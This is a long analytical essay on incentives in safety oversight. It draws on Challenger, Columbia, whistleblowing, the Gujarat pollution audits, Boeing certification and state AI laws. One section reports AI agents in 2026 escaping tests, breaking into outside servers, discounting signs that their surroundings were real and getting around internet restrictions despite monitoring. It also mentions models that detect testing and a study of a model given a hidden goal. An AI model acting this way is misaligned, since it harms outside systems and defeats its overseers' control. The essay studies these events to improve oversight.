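Thomsen's research measures profits, debt and survival, so it doesn't show that foundation-owned companies do less harm to outsiders, and some have done a lot of harm. A charitable foundation owns more than 90% of the German engineering company Bosch, which supplied software that Volkswagen used to cheat in tests of its diesel cars. In 2019 prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise its staff properly. The employees who worked on the software had a reason to please Volkswagen, their customer, even though Bosch's main owner had no shareholders to enrich.

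A foundation's distance from the company's managers seems to matter too. Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. The companies did better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from their managers, for instance by having fewer people serve on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen think this distance helps a foundation's directors judge the company objectively. If it also helps them judge safety, OpenAI could strengthen its foundation by having fewer directors sit on both boards, and Anthropic's trust could become more independent by no longer consulting the company about new trustees.

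## Staff inside the organisation: accepting risk, speaking up and leaving

A board or a trust can act on a danger only if somebody tells it, so every check on a company depends on staff noticing dangers and reporting them. Many people at AI companies took their jobs because they worry about AI, but good intentions have not prevented disasters elsewhere. The best-studied example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

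### The decision to launch Challenger

Two large booster rockets helped lift the shuttle. A Utah company, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings to keep burning gas from escaping. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eaten into one of the rings, which nobody had expected. They studied the damage, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and judged the risk acceptable.

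More damage followed on later flights. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had blown past the first ring in a joint. That July a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in a memo that the problem could kill people. Thiokol set up a team to work on the joint, and the shuttle kept flying.

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall well below freezing overnight. That evening, in a telephone conference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida, Thiokol's engineers argued that cold rubber would be stiffer and slower to seal the joint. Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature at the coldest previous launch.

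NASA's managers challenged the evidence because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold didn't clearly explain the damage. One senior NASA engineer said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked Thiokol whether it wanted him to wait until April to launch.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their objections until they saw that they were persuading no one. The most senior manager in the room then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA that it now supported the launch. Thiokol's representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the recommendation,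 so his boss in Utah signed it. The NASA officials with the final say never heard about the argument.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. They had concentrated on the flights with damaged rings, which included both warm and cold launches, and had left out the flights without damage. A presidential commission later counted both groups and found damage after only 3 of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, but after all 4 launches at 63°F or below.

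### Why following the rules did not help

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to please a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reported that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they had broken them under pressure.

Each time the shuttle's O-rings came back damaged, engineers reported it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, as NASA's procedures required. They treated every safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable, so the next review began from a looser standard. Nobody had to lie, and each step looked reasonable to the people who took it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet.

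A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. If every flight had a one-in-25 chance of ending in disaster, the first 24 would still have had about a 38% chance of all avoiding one. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot gives little assurance about the next.

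The rules also weakened the engineers' case on the evening before the launch. NASA expected numbers, but Boisjoly had photographs of soot and a good sense of how rubber behaves in the cold. The engineers knew this was a poor argument by the organisation's normal standards. OpenAI's expert testers had a similar problem in April 2025, when they could say only that an update that made the model flatter users felt slightly off.

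Vaughan's explanation fits the five years before the launch better than it fits the private half-hour, when managers with a customer waiting on the line overruled the people who knew most about the rings. Still, it implies that harsher punishment for breaking rules would have changed little, because hardly anyone broke them. A limit that NASA could not loosen after each safe flight might have helped more, as might a reviewer who had not spent years getting used to the damage.

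NASA reorganised its safety work after Challenger, but the pattern returned. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and struck its left wing. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on most earlier flights for which pictures existed, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit and didn't get them. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

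The investigators wrote that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. They also described a screensaver NASA had sent its managers that counted down to a launch deadline for the space station.

### Whether good organisations can avoid disasters

Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, doubted that better management could prevent every such accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that a system with two features will sooner or later have a serious accident, however hard its staff try. The first feature is complexity, meaning that the parts affect each other in ways the operators can't foresee. The second is tight coupling, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

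At Three Mile Island, for example, a valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water. Perrow argues that adding safety devices does not always help, because each one is another part that can fail or mislead.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which did dangerous work every day with few accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, spare equipment and staff, leaders who put safety before output, and authority for whoever is closest to the danger. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a problem on the flight deck can stop the landings.

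The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long list of near misses in the archives, although he had expected the record to favour the optimists because there had never been an accidental nuclear war. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, in October 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

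Sagan also found a case where a backup created a new danger. American bombers circled near a radar station in Greenland, partly so that commanders could check whether the station still existed if they lost contact with it. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the station with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one of the bombs had gone off, commanders could have mistaken the explosion for an attack on the station.

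Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. The evidence didn't fully support it, because the war that people feared didn't happen, so some safeguards must have worked. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, since it doesn't predict how long a system will run before it fails. But the Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and studied few bad ones for comparison.

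AI developers can reasonably conclude that a good safety culture makes accidents rarer but can't rule them out. If a company could not tolerate even one accident, it should also loosen the coupling, for instance by running its most dangerous tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet. The organisations that the Berkeley group admired also had the advantage of technology that changed slowly. A carrier crew practises with much the same aircraft for years, whereas staff at an AI company may get a new model every few weeks.

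### The models that left their tests in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The agents were looking for information to help them complete their task. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had entered outside systems too. Of these first cases, only OpenAI's involved a model getting out of a closed test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In the others, staff had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

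Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a wrong setting had accidentally connected the models to the real internet. The models then discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

Both companies stopped some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, as Fortune reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By then OpenAI had also paused part of its training.

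These first incidents look more like Perrow's accidents than like Challenger. A wrong setting is an ordinary error that would hardly have mattered with a model that couldn't break into anything. It became serious when combined with a very capable model and a task that rewarded persistence. To show that staff had normalised the danger, we would need records of smaller escapes that they had seen and accepted beforehand. The companies' public accounts don't settle whether there were any such escapes.

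Later events fit Vaughan's pattern somewhat better. OpenAI tightened its controls, and then a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of one employee's resignation. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from its models' own actions and released its September model anyway. On paper, that matches the sequence Vaughan described at NASA of a warning, a review, an acceptance of the risk and a launch. Any careful organisation that decides a risk is worth taking follows the same steps, so the two cases can be told apart only over several rounds, by whether the limit moves each time to accommodate the latest result.

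In other respects the companies behaved differently from NASA. They told the public within weeks and interrupted profitable work, whereas NASA never paused flights over the O-rings. OpenAI's 30-minute rule on security alerts also places the burden of proof better than NASA did, because anyone who wants to carry on must show that the alarm was false. Such a rule will be hard to keep up if most alerts are false. A shorter pause after a fifth escape than after the first would be good evidence of normalisation.

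Companies may also now prepare only for the kind of accident they have just had. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang warn that development teams may plan only for the dangers that come to mind easily. They recommend listing many possible harms before choosing which to work on.

### An insider's criticism of OpenAI's culture

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that the company's culture was broken. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports that his main complaint was about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards when they appear.

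Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He called his colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with a background in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk, 凤凰网 reports.

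OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its test systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

The reply has some force. OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier because of its test results, before any customer had used the model, which is hard to describe as releasing first and fixing later. The training pause in August is a weaker defence because it followed a break-in, and fixing things after a failure is the habit Robinson criticised.

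His remedy is more doubtful than his complaint. NASA had layers of review and thick manuals, and it was through these that its engineers came to accept the damage as normal. Nuclear engineers know what a safe reactor looks like, while Robinson himself says that AI research still lacks a full definition of an aligned model, one that acts as people intend. Still, hiring people from older industries would be cheap, and they might notice habits that everyone else has stopped seeing.

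### What staff stand to lose

Boisjoly lost most of his career at Thiokol after he told the commission what had happened. An employee who speaks up at an AI company may have more money at stake than he did, because much of the pay comes as shares that vest only after the employee has stayed for a certain time. Many researchers are also foreigners whose right to live in the United States depends on their job. Skilled workers usually hold an H-1B visa, and if they lose their job they generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change to a different status or leave the country. Since only a handful of companies train frontier models, a person with a reputation for leaking has few other places to do the same work.

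In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave the company a similar power. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and it released former staff from their promises. Even if OpenAI never took back any shares, the threat could have kept people quiet. *openai mojo*, a commentary on the website of the writer Gwern, adds that as of July 2025 the company had not given up its power to stop former employees from selling their shares. Being unable to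 sell could be nearly as bad as losing the shares for someone whose savings are all in the company.

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details about what OpenAI had done wrong. Anyone in their position may break their contract by giving details, but the public has little reason to believe them without any.

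### The firings of October 2026

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. It denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

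The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Chan notes that OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

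Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A frontier developer has good reasons to guard its secrets, since a description of how a model broke out of a test might help somebody repeat it. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, pointed out that the type of information matters a great deal and said the company should say more about it.

Meanwhile, if the researchers' former colleagues can't tell what was off limits, their safest course is to tell outside evaluators as little as possible, even if OpenAI was entirely justified. The researchers said they feared this effect. OpenAI could reduce it by letting someone independent read the evidence and publish a verdict, or by writing down in advance what staff may tell an evaluator.

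Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has forbidden frontier developers to punish some employees for reporting certain dangers or violations. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If an employee can show that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

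But SB 53 protects reports only to certain people, mainly California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. The list excludes journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. Based on the public account of the October dispute, the law would therefore do little to protect conversations with METR. It also leaves out employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, although an ordinary engineer may be the first to see that a test has the wrong settings. Adding approved evaluators to the list would be a small but useful change, since some of them now work on OpenAI's premises.

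### What makes people report problems

Protection against dismissal may not be enough for staff who speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than the auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices financial markets. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with very different duties.

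Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. If a company defrauds the US government, an employee can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, since health care differs from other industries in many ways. But its size suggests that many people in other industries knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

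Rewards would be harder to arrange for AI safety than for fraud, because a dangerous model that hasn't yet hurt anyone leaves no money to recover. Paying a share of the fine wouldn't achieve much either. Even 20% of New York's maximum fine for a first violation would be $200,000, which may be far less than the company stock a researcher would put at risk. A reward also requires a definite violation, but a tester's most valuable warning might be that something looks odd.

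Aviation has a better model for warnings of that kind. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, pilots from another airline had nearly made the same mistake. Their company had warned its own crews, but the warning never reached the airline whose plane later crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to start reporting such near misses, but few trusted the agency because it could also take away their licences.

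In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the collection of reports to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, under a program called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they share what they learn. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns about the violation from someone else. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot can't rely on it repeatedly.

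Immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to report, because a report works as a kind of insurance, and the independent collector makes the promise believable. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports since then. That volume shows that professionals will describe their own mistakes if they trust the recipient. Nobody can say how many lives this has saved, because people choose what to report and flying also became safer for many other reasons.

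An AI version of the pilots' reporting system could collect accounts of wrong settings, ignored alerts and models that nearly escaped. California already receives reports of critical incidents from the companies, but near-miss reports are worth more because near misses are much more common than disasters. The main difficulty would be keeping staff anonymous. Any of thousands of pilots could have written a report about a badly managed landing approach, while perhaps only five people worked on a particular test of a particular model. Whoever collects the reports might have to wait and combine several before publishing anything. The system would also need a rule for trade secrets, or staff would risk the accusation OpenAI made in October.

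### Leaving in protest

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight if the person might leave, but if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first and nobody remains to complain. Hirschman had seen this happen to the Nigerian railways, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries while the service stayed bad.

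Jacob Coxon combined speaking up with leaving when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Fortune. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

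People often suspect that those who warn about AI want to make their company sound powerful, or that they speak up only after becoming rich. Readers online made the second complaint about Robinson's essay. Coxon is harder to dismiss in this way. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked that company too.

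Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not of misconduct, which he didn't allege. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He also described how danger can become routine. Models that recognise when they are being tested used to be science fiction, he said, and were now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Vaughan heard engineers talk about damaged rings in much the same way.

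A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to follow Coxon's example. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. On this view, a researcher who makes a model slightly safer may also help the company release it sooner.

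The most useful part of the appeal is Bengio's account of how he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He was a university professor, so share prices and launch dates don't explain his reasoning. Love of the work was enough to cause it, and limiting pay would not remove that motive.

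Bengio also quotes Coxon on why others stayed. Coxon described an almost resigned atmosphere in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Their reasoning resembles the marginal-risk argument that companies make about their rivals, applied to a single job. Each person may be right that quitting alone would change nothing, but when a few hundred people act on that belief, they keep the race going.

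### The case for staying

Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. A tester who leaves cannot see the next model's results. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon carried weight partly because Hubinger was still in his job. Anyone who leaves Anthropic for a competitor also loses their vote on whether the founders can overrule the company's trust.

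Whether a resignation does any good depends on the replacement. Suppose a researcher would find ten serious faults a year and the replacement would find eight. By leaving, the researcher gains the freedom to speak but lets two more faults through each year. If the replacement would find only three, seven more would get through. If many careful people leave at once, equally careful replacements are probably harder to find.

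A mass departure could have a different effect, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 when most of the staff threatened to leave. But those employees included the people who build the models. If only the safety staff leave, the company has to delay a release only if a law or a firm company rule requires their tests. Otherwise, it may simply run fewer tests. Bengio's appeal would therefore do more good with regulation in place, but he doubts that it will arrive in time.

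Staff who stay to object can end up being heard but ignored. Hirschman gave the example of US officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government to argue against it. Their colleagues treated them as the official doubters, listened politely and carried on. This let the doubters feel they had done their duty and their colleagues feel they had heard both sides. Hirschman also explained why such people find it hard to leave. Someone who quits a bad restaurant never has to eat there again, but an official who resigns still lives with the war, and a researcher who leaves an AI company still lives with whatever it builds. As things get worse, it can seem more important to stay and prevent further harm.

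Both sides have interests that could bias their judgement. A researcher with unvested shares has a reason to believe that they do more good by staying. Bengio has a reason to believe that researchers do more good by leaving, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI and needs researchers, although that doesn't explain why he changed his own life before it existed. As a partial defence, a new employee could write down which events would make them object formally and which would make them resign, and give the list to a friend outside the company. The friend would then still have a record of what the employee decided if one of those events happened two years later and everyone in the office had an explanation for it.

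## Auditors and regulators have incentives too

If a company's staff can't or won't report a danger, outsiders may have to find it. But inspectors and officials also have careers, clients and budgets to protect, and an inspector who depends on a company for work has an incentive to overlook its faults. The best evidence on how to remove that incentive comes from polluting factories in India.

### Auditors who work for the polluter

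In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered many of the most polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. A plant with a bad report could face closure.

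However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors known to be lenient got more work, and those who invented the readings could also charge less. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, which the researchers had picked at random, joined the new system, and the others continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

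1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

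The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in smoke, the auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

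The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so more honest firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits made a difference because Gujarat's regulator acted on them. It seldom imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, but it threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

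The result for pollution is less certain than the result for honesty. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe the high readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

We also can't tell from the experiment how much each part of the system contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. The researchers argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat tests, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent their readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat tests.

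Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, but by 2019 it hadn't introduced repeat tests at the plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials gave no reason. 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, suggests that the regulator may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have used their influence. Repeat tests were the part most likely to catch a dishonest auditor, so we can't assume that the state's system works as well without them as the experiment did. Two other Indian states considered similar reforms but made no changes.

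### Garages that compete to pass cars

Competition between inspectors can make them more lenient. In New York State, drivers take their cars to licensed private garages for emissions tests. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. They had much more to gain from repairs, which cost over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

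Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The estimate was slightly higher after Bennett and colleagues accounted for the neighbourhood and each car's age, mileage and model.

Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when other garages were nearby. This suggests that the others were responding to competition, not just learning tricks from their neighbours. Competition also had a larger effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate. New garages were especially lenient, probably because they had few regular customers and couldn't attract more with lower prices.

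The state tried to police the garages with nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, and that year it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The garages still had a reason to be lenient, because drivers want to pass and can choose which garage does the test, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in that choice.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that the design is safe. The agency has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers. These employees still work for the manufacturer, but their task is to check the design as the FAA would.

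Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this system. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

In 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a Boeing survey that month, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure".

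Some of these employees raised concerns about the 737 MAX inside Boeing but didn't tell the FAA, and no rule required them to. The committee's investigators also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, for instance over the 787's lightning protection. In a later survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% said that outside influence on the agency was excessive and affected safety.

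The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Months before it came out, Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied at a December 2019 House hearing that the certification system was broken but conceded that it could improve, Good Morning America reported. The amount of delegation can't explain the crashes by itself. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, yet American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

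The FAA was supposed to keep control of new and safety-critical designs, but investigators concluded that it had given Boeing some work it should have done itself. An expert panel later made 53 recommendations on delegation, 44 of them to Boeing, and the agency accepted all of them, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

An AI regulator would face the same shortage of experts and would probably have to let developers run many routine tests themselves. It could still insist on checking any ability that no earlier model had, and it could require the employees who run the tests to report serious concerns to it directly.

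### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Most outside testing of AI models resembles Gujarat's old system in that the developer decides who gets to test the model. Payment is less of a problem for some evaluators. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute. But both still need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. Paying evaluators from a central fund would therefore do only half of what the Gujarat experiment did, unless somebody other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

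Money can also affect outside testing without the public knowing. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December 2024. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders couldn't judge the score properly without knowing about the arrangement.

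An evaluator also needs enough access to find a fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result supports giving evaluators more access than a customer has.

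A regulator could use the same method for AI in place of Gujarat's repeat tests. From time to time, it could give evaluators a model with a hidden fault that it already knew about, without telling them which model it was. Evaluators that kept missing such faults would lose work, and those that found them could earn a bonus. Repeat tests are less useful for AI because two good evaluators may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings.

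Finally, there is the question of who controls what evaluators publish. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report because it drew on confidential information. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, but the power to block a report also lets a company suppress conclusions it dislikes. A better contract would let the developer remove specified secrets but always allow the evaluator to publish its verdict and disclose that information had been withheld.

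Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories because few groups can test a frontier model well, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where auditors need to get to know a client. A regulator could assign each evaluator to a developer for two or three years and then rotate the evaluators.

### What three state laws require

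Under California's SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law bans materially false statements about these risks, but the state can punish only the false statements it discovers. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

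New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue threshold. It also requires them to publish safety frameworks, and to report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. A specialised office could learn to recognise evasive reports, but the act doesn't require a yearly outside audit either.

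Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois law therefore includes regular outside checks, which Gujarat already had before the experiment. None of the three states assigns auditors at random, pays them from a central fund or sends a second team to repeat a sample of their work. Gujarat's auditors were also formally independent before the experiment, yet they falsely reported compliance in almost a third of their readings. Illinois has until 2028 to avoid the same problem. It could keep a list of qualified auditors, charge each developer a fee and choose the auditor itself.

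Auditors also need a standard that the developer can't weaken. If they check only whether a company has followed its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework can easily pass. Penalties matter too. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because they feared closure, but the fines in these laws are small for a frontier developer.

### Private regulators for hire

Governments may never hire enough experts to keep up with AI. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a solution in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for customers, so they would have a reason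 to invent cheaper, less disruptive tests.

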